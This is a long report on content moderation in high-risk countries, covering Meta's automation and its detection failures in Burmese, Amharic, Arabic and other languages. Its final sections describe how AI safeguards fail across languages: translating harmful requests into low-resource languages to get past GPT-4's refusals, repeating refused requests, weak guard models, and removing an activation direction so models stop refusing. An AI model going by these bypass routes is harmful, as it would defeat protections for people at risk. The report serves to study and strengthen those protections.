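In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced a policy of "more speech and fewer mistakes", under which automated systems would concentrate on illegal content and the most severe violations. According to Human Rights Myanmar, which compared Meta's global figures, removals for violence and incitement fell from 11.5 million in the second half of 2024 to 1.4 million in the second half of 2025, and removals for hateful conduct fell from 12.2 million to 2.5 million. Some of that drop must come from Meta no longer removing posts it should have left up, but the figures don't show how much. Meta also doesn't break the figures down by country, so nobody outside the company can tell how the change affected Myanmar.

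Meta also lifted some restrictions on what people could say about immigration and gender, which are contested topics in American politics. Human Rights Myanmar objected in *Meta/Facebook changes threaten Myanmar’s digital space* that hate against the Rohingya often takes the form of claims about illegal migration. A rule written for one country's debate can therefore weaken protection in another, even if the company's staffing there stays the same.

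Meta has been relying on fewer moderators and more AI. In 2025 a contractor in Barcelona laid off 2,062 people, citing the end of its moderation contract with Meta, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). In March 2026 Meta (2026) said it would rely less on outside moderators as AI systems took over more of the work. It cut 8,000 jobs in May, some of them in the teams that deal with abuse, according to APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*. By June, AI was doing half of Meta's content review, according to an Axios story cited in Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026). Meta planned to raise that share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*.

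Meta employees told the Guardian in November that some teams had lost half their staff and that the AI systems struggled with nuance, particularly outside English. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) also quotes Meta's reply that its newer systems, on average, make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more violations. Both accounts can be right. If Burmese makes up 1% of all decisions, mistakes in Burmese could double and raise total mistakes by only about 1%, which an improvement in English would hide. Meta would have to publish results by language to settle the question.

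### Criteria for sharing out protection

BSR recognized in 2018 that if Facebook hired staff for Myanmar, people in other countries would expect the same, and Facebook would need a reason for treating countries differently. BSR proposed three criteria: the severity of the human rights risks, the company's market share in the country, and its leverage (its power to change what happens).

Market share is a better measure than the number of users because it shows how much people depend on the service. Myanmar had far fewer Facebook users than India, but almost everyone online there used Facebook. Leverage is harder to use as a criterion. A company can always change its own service, even where it has no influence over the government, so weak influence is a poor reason to do nothing. Hiring staff in a country can also reduce leverage. Most people BSR consulted wanted Facebook staff in Myanmar,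 but some feared that the authorities would threaten those staff or seize equipment to obtain data or removals. BSR thought it unclear whether Facebook could have banned the generals in 2018 with employees in the country. Reviewers assigned to a country may work better from a neighbouring one.

Facebook's ranking of countries already covered severity and something close to market share, but it didn't specify what a high-ranked country was entitled to, or by when.

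The UN Guiding Principles are a starting point for such a rule. They expect every company to find out how its business could harm people, act to prevent that harm, and check whether the action worked, a process called human rights due diligence. In places affected by conflict, they call for heightened due diligence because the harm is likely to be more severe. A company then has to check more thoroughly and more often, and understand both its product and the conflict, including who is fighting and how the company's decisions could help one side. In Ethiopia, Facebook banned the Oromo Liberation Army, a rebel group, but left up the accounts of other armed groups and governments that human rights groups had also accused of atrocities. International Crisis Group thought the ban might have been right, but couldn't tell how the company had decided on it.

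Heightened due diligence should also come before a global policy change takes effect. Human Rights Myanmar argues that Meta should have assessed how its January 2025 policy would affect high-risk countries, but found too little published information to tell whether it had. In December 2021, Meta's Oversight Board, which the company set up to review its moderation decisions, called for an independent assessment of how moderation performed in conflicts. Meta declined, saying it had done its own assessment and couldn't publish it for safety and privacy reasons.

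### An invented example

Suppose a company has 100 reviewers for two countries. Country A has 50 million users and is peaceful, so it gets a risk weight of 1. Country B has 2 million users and a serious risk of mass violence, so it gets a weight of 25. If the company divides its reviewers by number of users, A gets about 96 and B about 4. If it multiplies users by risk weight, both countries score 50 million and get 50 reviewers each.

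Four reviewers who each work 40 hours a week cover 160 of the week's 168 hours, so they couldn't keep one desk staffed around the clock, even if they all read every language spoken in B. Fifty reviewers could staff about twelve desks. This leaves each reviewer in Country A with a million users instead of about 520,000, so more violations there will stay up and more people will wait longer for an appeal.

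The even split depends on the weight of 25, which nobody can measure. Halving the weight would give B 33 reviewers, doubling it would give B 67, and a weight of 5 would give B 17.

| Risk weight of country B | Reviewers for A | Reviewers for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 4 |
| 5 | 83 | 17 |
| 12.5 | 67 | 33 |
| 25 | 50 | 50 |
| 50 | 33 | 67 |

Two experts who agree that B is dangerous could easily give it weights that differ by a factor of four, and a manager who wants a particular answer can choose the weight that produces it. Weights also go out of date. B's weight could rise tenfold in the week that fighting starts, and a classifier that takes a year to build would not be ready.

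Even so, with any weight of 5 or more, B gets at least four times as many reviewers as it would if they were divided by number of users. The company can be confident that B needs a real team without knowing whether the right number is 17 or 67. A sensible policy would first set a minimum of enough people to read the main languages at all hours, then use the weights to divide the remaining staff. The minimum matters more than the formula because a smaller team can't do the job.

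### Following the people at risk

AI providers can't simply copy this calculation, because their customers are often not where the harm falls. An operator may work far from the conflict, like the French firm that used AI to write about Congo. Others come from countries the provider has blocked. Anthropic officially has no customers in Iran, so the calculation would give Iran a score of zero whatever its risk weight, even though Iranian security units used Claude to build tools for watching people there.

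The example works again if a provider counts the people who could be targeted instead of its customers, because Country B has 2 million people at high risk whether or not any of them has an account. But a list of countries still misses some people at risk. The Chinese state security bureau that Anthropic banned was also interested in activists in Canada, which would score low on any index of mass violence. The provider's list therefore also needs to include threatened groups, such as Uyghurs, Tigrayans and Rohingya, wherever they live.

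BSR's criteria also need adjusting for AI providers. Severity means the same for a provider as for a platform, but market share matters less because a single account can supply a whole network of news sites. The provider has the most leverage while an operation is being prepared, when closing an account can interrupt the work, because it can't take the material down once it has been published.

Extra attention to a group at risk should go into reviewers who know its situation, tests of the safeguards in the languages of both the group and its attackers, and investigations that start from known threats to the group. It shouldn't go into flagging everyone who mentions the group. Lowering the threshold for flagging the word "Rohingya", for example, would first catch Rohingya people, journalists and aid workers, who are among the people who write about the group most.

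### Whether providers can afford it

One objection is that no AI provider can staff every country. Facebook had over 40,000 people working on safety and security in 2021, but according to International Crisis Group it moderated only 70 of the more than 110 languages in which it operated. Someone BSR interviewed in 2018 wondered whether moderation could be scaled to the 150 or more countries where people used Facebook.

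An AI provider can't cover every country equally, but covering only those at the top of a ranked list would take far fewer people. Sissons and Isaac wrote that Facebook had put significant resources into more than 30 countries with active conflict or unrest. Thirty teams the size of its Myanmar team would have taken 3,000 people, less than a tenth of its safety workforce. That many people would still be a lot for an AI provider, but the Myanmar team had to handle posts from 20 million users. A provider's specialists would read only flagged conversations and investigate leads, so a few people for each group at risk might be enough. No provider has published the numbers needed to test this.

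Better models have also made language coverage cheaper. Meta says its newer systems work in the languages of 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, and can add capacity in any of them as needed. If they work as described, a company no longer has to wait a year for a classifier when a war starts, a delay that hurt Ethiopia. The Oversight Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, also saw potential for significant benefits in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, if the proposals live up to their goals. But a system that can answer in Tigrinya may still answer wrongly, and only people who know Tigrinya can check. For each place or group high on its list, a provider could keep a few such people on contract and have them write test cases before a crisis begins. This would cost far less than a standing team, and reviewers are hard to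 find and train once fighting starts.

Any ranking will sometimes be wrong, and one updated every six months can miss a war that starts between updates. A provider can keep part of its team unassigned to respond to such cases. It can also let outsiders look for mistakes. Platformer noted that Facebook's criteria were neither public nor open to outside review. Publishing the whole list could show abusers which places nobody is monitoring, a risk BSR raised about detailed enforcement guidelines. But a provider could safely publish its criteria, what help each risk level entitles a place or group to, and how quickly that help must arrive.

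## Why automated detection failed in local languages

By early 2020 Facebook had ranked Ethiopia among the countries at highest risk, but it had no software that could find hate speech in Amharic or Oromo. Late investment was part of the reason, but automated detection also takes several steps, and any of them can fail in a language its designers didn't plan for. The system has to receive text in a form it can process, split it into units in the model's vocabulary, identify the language and dialect, and score the text with a model trained on suitable examples, and the company has to set a workable threshold for flagging. These failures are easy to overlook because they usually leave harmful posts unflagged.

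### Burmese in two encodings

Computers store text as numbers called code points, which a font turns into shapes on the screen. Most of the world uses a shared standard for these numbers, called Unicode. But in 2018, according to Su, over 90% of phones in Myanmar used Zawgyi, a font that uses the same range of numbers as Unicode but assigns them to Burmese characters differently. A post written on a Zawgyi phone appeared garbled on a Unicode phone, and vice versa.

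A classifier could receive the same slur as two different strings of numbers, depending on whether it was written in Zawgyi or Unicode. Even within Zawgyi, a vowel could be stored before or after its consonant and look the same to the reader. Facebook's *Integrating autoconversion* compares this to an alphabet in which CAT and CTA read the same. Some publishers put Zawgyi, Unicode and English versions of their text in a single post.

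Facebook responded by converting all text to Unicode before its classifiers processed it. But stored text doesn't record which encoding its writer used. Carr, Hoffman and Swartz, in a conference talk on Burmese search at Google, called identifying the encoding a hard problem with no perfect signal. Facebook trained a separate model, using posts of known encoding, to estimate which keyboard was more likely to have produced a given sequence of characters. The estimate is less reliable for very short texts, including many comments and messages. Facebook began using the conversion in the second half of 2018, about a year after the army began its operations against the Rohingya.

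That August, a company official had acknowledged to Reuters that Facebook's systems had difficulty interpreting Burmese script. Reuters also tried the feature that translated posts into English. A post from August 2017 urged people to kill every "kalar", a slur for Muslims, that they saw in Myanmar. Facebook translated it as "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar". The mistranslation shows what a reviewer without Burmese would have had to work with, but not what the classifier would have done, since Facebook said it used a different system to detect hate speech.

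User reports couldn't make up for the weak software. People with Zawgyi phones couldn't properly read Facebook's help pages, which were in Unicode, and Su gives this as one reason they reported so few posts. In other countries, the reporting tools had different defects. Culliford and Heath (2021) report in *Facebook knew about, failed to police, abusive content globally* that, until 2020, a fault hid the text accompanying some reported photos and videos from Facebook's review system, so the system couldn't assess death threats in that text.

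### Characters and words that a model can't represent

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into pieces from a fixed list, the language model's vocabulary, and the model learns how each piece tends to be used. When a character isn't on the list, the tokenizer replaces it with a marker for "unknown". Rest of World's *AI moderation is no match for hate speech in Ethiopian languages* (2023) describes a study by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American research and advocacy group. The study found that some multilingual models lack entire characters of the alphabet used for Tigrinya, a language with more than 7 million speakers. If a threat and a greeting both turn into unknown markers, the model can't tell them apart, and more training won't help until somebody adds the missing characters to the vocabulary. The study didn't test Meta's own models, so it shows a weakness of the technology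 but not the cause of any particular failure in Ethiopia.

A model can have every character it needs in its vocabulary and still split words in the wrong places. For *Think Outside the Data* (2025), Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha interviewed 22 specialists about how automated moderation goes wrong in Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic (the Arabic of Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia) and Quechua, a language of the Andes. All four are low-resource languages, meaning they have little digital text or labelled data to train on, although Tamil, Swahili and Maghrebi Arabic each have at least 80 million speakers. Most of the specialists were native speakers of one of the languages, and a few worked on safety teams at Meta, OpenAI or TikTok. Interviews of 40 to 60 minutes are a good way to learn how a system fails, but they can't show how often each failure occurs or how much harm gets through because of it.

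Common tokenizers split words into pieces based on how often letters appear together, which suits English. But Quechua builds long words out of meaningful parts. *Rimanqakuma*, "they will definitely speak", joins *rima-* (speak), *-nqa* (the future) and *-kuma* (emphasis). If the tokenizer splits words in the middle of these parts, the model learns from meaningless fragments. A Quechua linguist told Shahid and colleagues that results improved significantly with a tokenizer based on the language's grammar.

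Developers often clean up text before a model processes it, which can remove what makes it offensive. One step reduces words to their roots. A Tamil word for nipples, frequent in sexual harassment, was reduced to a root meaning "sprout", and the model ignored it. Another step corrects playful spelling, changing "baaaad" to "bad". Tamil speakers stretch the word for "yes" to show enthusiasm and the word for "mother" in gendered slurs. The two can end up spelled alike, so the correction can turn an insult into agreement.

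### Identifying the language and dialect

A platform has to identify a post's language before it can send the post to the right classifier or reviewer. Specialists in Tamil said that identification tools often confuse Tamil mixed with English, which is common online in South India, with similar mixtures based on Kannada or Telugu. Specialists in Arabic said the tools mix up Arabic, Farsi and Urdu because their scripts overlap. One company had Kenyan moderators label Swahili dialects they didn't understand, and its attempts to match posts to the right moderators often failed because the software couldn't identify the language properly.

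Facebook could truthfully list Arabic among its languages while having few reviewers who understood some of its dialects. Arabic has about 30 dialects, and the internal documents that Haugen disclosed show that both Facebook's software and its reviewers struggled with them. Most of the reviewers were Moroccan, according to the Associated Press' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021), and some relied on Google Translate. Culliford and Heath quote an internal document that describes reviewers from Yemen, Libya and the Gulf states as "either missing or have very low representation". Yemen was at war at the time.

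The Associated Press also reports that moderators flagged inoffensive Arabic posts as terrorist content "77 percent of the time", without explaining what the percentage refers to. It probably means that 77% of the posts flagged as terrorism were harmless, a precision of 23%. It is less likely to mean that moderators flagged 77% of all the harmless posts they saw, because very little ordinary Arabic would then have passed review. The documents recommended recruiting from countries with few reviewers and restricting each reviewer to dialects they knew.

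### Training data and changing vocabulary

A classifier needs examples that people have labelled as breaking a rule or not. A company that lacks them in some languages can train a model mostly on English and apply it to the others, a method called cross-lingual transfer. Meta said in 2019 that one of its models needed no extra training data in a new language. But the meaning of an insult often doesn't transfer. The Center for Democracy and Technology gives the example of *uso*, the Basque word for dove, which is also a slur against effeminate men. In English text, doves are mostly associated with peace. A Swahili researcher gave Shahid and colleagues another example, from Google's Perspective API, a widely used tool that scores how toxic a comment is. Americans call a friend "dawg", but the word is disrespectful in Kenya, and the tool applied the American standard.

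Automated detection sometimes failed because the necessary data or classifiers didn't exist. The Associated Press reported that Facebook had no collection of local slurs from which to build filters in Afghanistan. BSR found that during the May 2021 war in Israel and Gaza, the company had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew.

Vocabulary also changes quickly in a conflict, often because a leader has introduced a new term. Amnesty International (2023) traced an example in Ethiopia. Even before the war, Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed had called leaders of the TPLF, the party that ran Tigray, "daytime hyenas". He then called the party's forces the "junta", and government supporters began using both terms for Tigrayans in general. A former Facebook moderator described seeing the words spread this way after Abiy used them. A filter can't just block "junta", because newspapers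 use it for any military government. The classifier's maintainers have to notice that the word has come to mean an ethnic group, collect new examples, have people label them and retrain the model while the war goes on.

Hate speech in Swahili changed between elections. In the violence after Kenya's 2007 election, people used the word *madoadoa* ("spots") to spread hatred. In 2022 they used a phrase from a popular song. A classifier trained on hate speech from the earlier election would have learned to flag *madoadoa* but not the song phrase.

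Most hateful posts don't contain an explicit threat. Of the 232 posts that Human Rights Myanmar collected on Facebook, 75% contained slurs or mocked an identity, 61% accused a whole group of being criminals or a threat, and only 1% called for imminent physical harm. The group left out the most dangerous posts, which it reported immediately, but says that including them wouldn't have changed the order of these categories. A classifier built to find calls for violence would miss most of this material. It is also harder to label than calls for violence, and even specialists can disagree about where an insult becomes a violation.

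### What Facebook covered in Ethiopia

Ethiopia has 89 native languages, according to *In Ethiopia, Facebook allowed posts inciting violence to go viral for years* (Bhatnagar, 2021), an article for the American media watchdog Media Matters. An internal audit in 2020 found that Facebook could not automatically detect hate speech in either of the two largest, Amharic and Oromo. In June 2021, in a post about the coming election, Facebook (2021) announced that it could now do so in both. Reports that Facebook still had no hate speech classifier for Ethiopia in late 2021 therefore seem to describe the situation in 2020.

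In October 2021 Haugen told a US Senate subcommittee that Facebook's integrity systems, the tools that find and limit abuse, covered two of six languages used in Ethiopia (allAfrica, *Facebook's Lack of Content Control Stokes Violence in Ethiopia*, 2021). A month later the company's *An Update on Our Longstanding Work to Protect People in Ethiopia* (Ndegwa and Smith, 2021) called its efforts "industry-leading". The company had reviewers and longer lists of slurs for Amharic, Oromo, Somali and Tigrinya, but its software detected hate speech in Amharic and Oromo and not in Somali or in Tigrinya, the main language of the region at the centre of the war. By April 2023, according to International Crisis Group, the software supported all four languages. Meta also told its Oversight Board about these improvements, but the board couldn't confirm any figures.

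Ndegwa and Smith did give one result. Between May and October 2021, Facebook acted on more than 92,000 items of hate speech in Ethiopia, about 98% of which it found before anyone reported them. Like the percentages for Myanmar, the 98% leaves out any hate speech that Facebook missed. That October, Haugen told British legislators of figures showing that Facebook caught only 3% to 5% of all hate speech, according to the UK Parliament's *Consideration of government’s draft Online Safety Bill* (2021). That estimate was for the whole site, and Haugen expected it to vary. The published figures for Ethiopia are consistent with about 1.8 million hateful items in those six months, if Facebook caught 5% of them, or with 115,000, if it caught 80%.

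The posts about Meareg Amare appeared within those six months. A better classifier might not have flagged them either, because a post can give a man's address and call him corrupt without explicitly attacking an ethnic group.

### Tests from outside

Because Facebook published so little, the best evidence about its classifiers comes from outsiders who tested them. In 2022 the campaign group Global Witness, the legal non-profit Foxglove and an independent researcher, Dagim Afework Mekonnen, tested whether Facebook would accept hate speech as advertising. Advertisements suited the test because Facebook reviews them before anyone sees them, so the testers could avoid spreading the material.

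Global Witness' *'Now is the time to kill'* reports a test of whether Facebook would detect hate speech in Amharic. The testers took 12 of the worst posts they could find, four against each of Ethiopia's three main ethnic groups, the Amhara, Oromo and Tigrayans. People had already reported all 12 to Facebook, which had removed most of them. The posts called for people to be killed, starved or driven out, or compared them to animals, and none relied on coded language. The testers submitted each one as an image of text on a plain background, with a future publication date, and deleted it once they had a decision. Facebook approved all 12, then told Global Witness that it shouldn't have. A week later the testers submitted two more, and Facebook approved both within hours. An earlier test that year had also found that Facebook failed to detect Burmese hate speech against the Rohingya.

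Twelve advertisements are a small sample, but missing all of them is informative. If Facebook's systems had caught even half of such advertisements, the chance of missing 12 in a row would have been about one in 4,000. Twelve misses are reasonably likely only if the systems caught fewer than about one in five. It is less clear how far this applies to ordinary posts, because the software had to extract the words from an image before scoring them and may have failed at that step. Meta also pointed out that it can review an advertisement again after it goes live, which the test couldn't measure. Global Witness argues that posts would do no better, because Facebook says it holds advertisements to a stricter standard. Even so, these were about the easiest violations in Amharic to recognise, and the company had announced Amharic detection a year earlier.

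*From Detection to Counterspeech* (Chala, 2026) tested three classifiers on 838 Amharic and Oromo posts from Facebook, X and TikTok. Two people labeled each post, and Chala excluded those that were too unclear to use. The Perspective API supports neither language, and it found only about a tenth of the hate speech even when given human translations into English. The other two classifiers, one trained on African languages and one on Amharic alone, did far better in Amharic. But the African-language model failed badly on Oromo, which has more native speakers than any other Ethiopian language. All three tools missed hate speech far more often than they flagged acceptable posts.

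The platforms' private classifiers may be better than these, but Chala points out a problem that would affect any classifier. When a tool doesn't work in a language, it returns nothing, so in the company's totals that language looks the same as one in which nobody breaks the rules. Meta and others are now handing moderation to large language models. These models still do worse in Amharic, Oromo and Tigrinya than in English, according to *AI models for detecting and generating hate speech* (Ibrahim, Mulford and Batista-Navarro, 2026).

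### Causes that weren't technical

Many of the specialists whom Shahid and colleagues interviewed didn't accept that these languages simply lack data. People write in them online every day, and the platforms hold what they write. Academic researchers used to collect some of this material, but Meta, X and Reddit have since restricted access, and some researchers gave up studying online harm in their region as a result. A TikTok employee said companies had become more protective of their data after ChatGPT appeared because they wanted to train their own models.

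A lack of money held back labelling more than a lack of method did. A former Meta employee said the company's safety team put the United States first because most of Meta's revenue came from Western markets. Big companies wanted datasets and tools from small local firms but wouldn't pay for them, and when the Quechua linguist's group approached Google, Google proposed that they work as volunteers. University teams relied on students and goodwill, and took months to label a small dataset. Engineers in Kenya and Tanzania couldn't buy the processors they needed locally and went through contacts in the US to get them.

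Shahid and colleagues trace these problems to colonial rule, which suppressed many of the languages and so left them with fewer dictionaries and digital texts. That may be true of Quechua, but companies can act without settling the history, because the study also found that several of the technical faults have known remedies, such as tokenizers that follow a language's grammar or paid labelling by people who speak the dialect. Shahid and colleagues attribute the neglect of these remedies to companies' weak financial interest in the markets concerned and their race to build models that work for any language. The interviews mostly cover one side of this, since only four of the 22 interviewees worked on safety at large companies. Those who did pointed out that big models spare people a great deal of distressing work.

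### The threshold and the review queue

The threshold for automated enforcement can matter as much as the quality of the model. After Meta restricted its automated enforcement in January 2025, the share of removed hateful posts that Meta found before users reported them fell from 95% to between 66% and 74%, according to Human Rights Myanmar's comparison of the second halves of 2024 and 2025. Total removals fell nearly fivefold, which means that removals after user reports stayed between 0.6 and 0.9 million and nearly the whole drop came from the automated systems.

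A weak classifier harms moderation more than its recall suggests. In an invented example, users send a million messages in some language, and 1,000 of them break the rules. A strong classifier finds 80% of the violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the permitted messages, while a weak one finds 40% and wrongly flags 0.5%. A team of reviewers can read 1,000 flagged messages, picked at random, and judges each one correctly. The team would catch about 445 violations with the strong classifier and about 74 with the weak one, a sixfold difference, although the strong classifier's recall is only twice as high.

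| | Strong classifier | Weak classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Violations flagged | 800 | 400 |
| Permitted messages flagged | 999 | 4,995 |
| Total flags | 1,799 | 5,395 |
| Precision | 44% | 7% |
| Violations found in 1,000 reviews | 445 | 74 |

The weak classifier has half the recall of the strong one and produces a queue three times as long, so the team finds only a sixth as many violations. Even a team more than five times the size, which could read all 5,395 messages in the queue, would find 400 violations, fewer than the original team finds with the strong classifier. Reading the highest-scored messages first would help to the extent that higher scores indicate likelier violations in that language.

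A classifier with a 0.5% false alarm rate can have high precision in a test and low precision on real traffic, because violations are much rarer in real traffic. In Chala's collection, 597 of the 838 posts were hateful. The weak classifier would flag about 239 of those and wrongly flag only one of the rest, for a precision above 99%. On real traffic, where one message in a thousand is a violation, its precision would be 7%. A company that reports precision from a test set therefore also has to report how common violations were in it. The same arithmetic applies to AI providers checking requests.

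Either classifier would let the company say that it supports the language. Facebook used the word this loosely, according to Haugen, who told British legislators that most of the 50 languages it claimed to support got "a tiny fraction of the safety systems that English gets". Employees wrote, apparently in 2021, that much anti-Muslim content in India was never flagged because the company lacked Hindi and Bengali classifiers. A spokesperson answered that the company had added hate speech classifiers in Hindi in 2018 and Bengali in 2020, with others for violence and incitement in 2021. Both statements could be true if the classifiers missed most of the content the employees were looking at. To find out, the company would have needed to measure recall and false alarms for each language and each rule, on recent posts that speakers of the language had labelled.

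## Language gaps in AI safeguards and signals that do not depend on words

AI providers serve people in many of the languages that Facebook's software couldn't read, and their safeguards once had the same weakness. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which translating harmful English requests into low-resource languages raised the share that got past GPT-4's safeguards from under 1% to 79%.

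Whether the language gap persists depends on the safeguard. Anyone with an account can test refusals by sending harmful requests and reading the answers, so the evidence on refusals is fairly direct. Outsiders can't test the monitors that OpenAI or Anthropic run, because most flags go only to the company. The evidence on monitors therefore comes mostly from open models that do a similar job.

### Refusals in current models

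Among the leading models, the gap is now small, and safeguards are sometimes stronger in other languages than in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports an exercise in which people checked an automated judge's verdicts. Safeguards tended to be slightly weaker in other languages than in English. Protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's rules, was the weakest.

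In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) sent 315 harmful requests in each of ten languages to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. They sent each request ten times to each of 61 configurations, many of which were the same model with different randomness settings. GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, but 22 configurations failed most often in English. Sixteen of those were versions of xAI's Grok, so the 22 represent only a handful of models. Grok gave unsafe answers to 22% of the English requests and 12% of the Bengali ones.

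A model that doesn't understand a request can look safe because its answer is useless. Zhang and colleagues found that incomprehension explained only about 2% of Grok's responses. They have no firm explanation for the reversal, and their sample included small, older models such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku.

They also found that answers in low-resource languages varied more from one attempt to the next, so a person who keeps repeating a refused request is probably more likely to get an answer in those languages than in English. A provider can spot this repetition in an account's history without understanding the language.

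*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) covers ten African languages, including Amharic and Oromo. For each language, it has about 2,000 requests based on situations in a country where people speak it. Half are harmful and half are innocent requests about the same situations. Native speakers labelled the requests and corrected the translations. An AI judge then scored the safety and language quality of several models' responses out of 100.

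| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

The two commercial models lose two to five points on safety outside English, while the open models in the lower rows lose 19 and 44. The judge was an OpenAI model, and Zhang and colleagues note that such judges can favour models from their own family, so OpenAI's lead may be somewhat smaller than it looks. The language scores show that weak models often failed to help with harmful requests because their answers were broken or incomplete, not because they refused. A test that counts only whether the user got help would rate these models as more cautious than they are,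 and that rating would drop as their grasp of the language improved.

The providers' own documents say less about languages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 states that output quality varies by language, and it lists its multilingual benchmarks under capabilities. Those benchmarks measure how well the models perform in other languages, but a model can understand a request and still answer it when it should refuse. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* includes a multilingual safety test based on automated checks. It reports the result as a change of a fraction of a percentage point from the previous model, averaged across languages. That figure doesn't show how the model handles Burmese, or whether the previous model handled it well.

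### Guard models and native speakers

A monitor has to judge other people's messages, which is a different task from declining to answer them. The nearest public equivalents are guard models, which judge whether a request or an answer is harmful. Azime and colleagues had a range of models classify the requests in their study as safe or unsafe. Nearly half of the guard models scored 53% or less on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. Since about half of the requests were harmful, random guessing would score around 50%. Meta's Llama Guard mostly erred by missing harmful requests, while several others mostly erred by flagging innocent ones.

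Commercial general-purpose models did much better, although one from DeepSeek scored about 15 points lower in African languages than in English. A provider can use its own large model as a monitor, but running one on every exchange costs more than running a small classifier. Small classifiers needn't be this weak, though. Azime and colleagues trained a model with 270 million parameters on their data, and it performed about as well as guard models up to 30 times its size. An open model adapted to African languages reached 90.6%.

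Sabadin and colleagues ran a stricter test in October 2026, using hate speech. They took public test cases in eleven languages, written or checked by native-speaking experts, and picked two kinds that are easy to confuse. The harmless cases resemble hate, such as friendly swearing or a sentence that quotes an insult to reject it. The hateful cases contain no slurs, swearing or explicit insults, so a system has to understand what the sentence means. Each language had roughly 900 harmless cases and 140 hateful ones, and the guard models judged a sample of at least 418 harmless ones.

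The five systems were a list of offensive words, a toxicity classifier, small and large versions of the guard model Qwen3Guard, and another guard model, PolyGuard. Sabadin and colleagues measured how often each system ranked a hateful case above a harmless one, with 0.5 being no better than chance and 1 being perfect. They compared this score with how accurately an individual native speaker labelled the same cases, averaging the accuracy on hateful and harmless cases so that the larger group didn't dominate. A system fell short in a language if it did worse than the native speakers by more than chance could explain.

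That happened in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, by 6 to 55 points. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where the standard was unusually low because the native speakers had labelled 55% of the harmless cases as hateful. The fourth was PolyGuard in Dutch.

Better systems scored higher in most languages but not all. In nine languages the average score rose from 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for the large one. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in romanised Hindi, the Latin-letter form people often use online, it stayed at 0.54. PolyGuard did no better in either, although its training had covered both languages. Native speakers scored 0.86 in Arabic and 0.92 in romanised Hindi, so the cases were readable. The table shows the large Qwen3Guard's results in four of the languages.

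| Language | Harmless cases flagged | Hateful cases missed | Ranking score | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26% | 9% | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Spanish | 31% | 9% | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Arabic | 29% | 63% | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Romanised Hindi | 20% | 77% | 0.54 | 0.92 |

The system wrongly flags Hindi speakers least often because it flags few of their messages of any kind, so a company that published only the first column of figures would seem to treat them best. The word list is the extreme case. Its Hindi entries are in Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi, so it matched nothing written in Latin letters, made no false alarms and missed every hateful case. To avoid rewarding models that flag very little, *BabelSafe* (2026), another comparison of guard models, highlights low false alarm rates only for models that catch at least half of the harmful content. The large Qwen3Guard would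 not meet that threshold in Arabic or romanised Hindi.

A safeguard can make both kinds of error at high rates in the same language. PolyGuard flagged 69% of the harmless Arabic cases, more than in any other language, and missed 16% of the hateful ones, nearly three times its rate in any other language except Hindi. Raising or lowering its threshold for Arabic would make one of those errors worse.

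None of the five is a provider's own monitor. The guard models are built to check requests to chatbots, but this test used them on hate speech. OpenAI and Anthropic have stronger models and far more data, so their monitors may do much better. The test cases are also short, artificial sentences. None of the eleven languages is low-resource, so results in Tigrinya or Burmese could be worse. Sabadin and colleagues also have a commercial interest, because all three have roles at Tuteliq, which sells detection of harmful behaviour in conversations. They tested none of its products, and have released their code and results so that others can check them.

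### Harm that a model registers but doesn't act on

How to fix a safeguard that fails in a particular language depends on why it fails. If the model has no usable internal sign that a Burmese request is harmful, it needs more training in Burmese. But the sign might be present and too weak to trigger a refusal. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, argue that this second problem explains many of the failures.

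In a test across 23 languages, three open models from Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama families refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages with plenty of text online and 43.9% in six low-resource languages, including Amharic and Burmese. In Amharic, the Qwen model refused 4.4% of harmful requests and 5.4% of harmless ones, so its refusals did not distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

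Aziz and colleagues then examined the models' activations, the lists of numbers a model produces as it processes a request. They averaged the activations for harmful requests in ten high-resource languages, did the same for harmless requests, and took the difference between the two averages. Measuring a new request's activations against this difference gives a harmfulness score. When they removed the component along this difference from the activations, the models largely stopped refusing, so it helps cause refusals.

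In low-resource languages, harmful requests still generally scored higher than harmless ones, even in many cases where the model answered the harmful ones. But harmful requests scored lower than they did in high-resource languages. As an invented example, suppose harmful English requests score about 8, harmless ones score about 2, and the model refuses above 5. If harmful Burmese requests average 4.5 and harmless ones average 0.5, the model will answer most of the harmful ones, although a cut-off of 2.5 would separate the two groups well.

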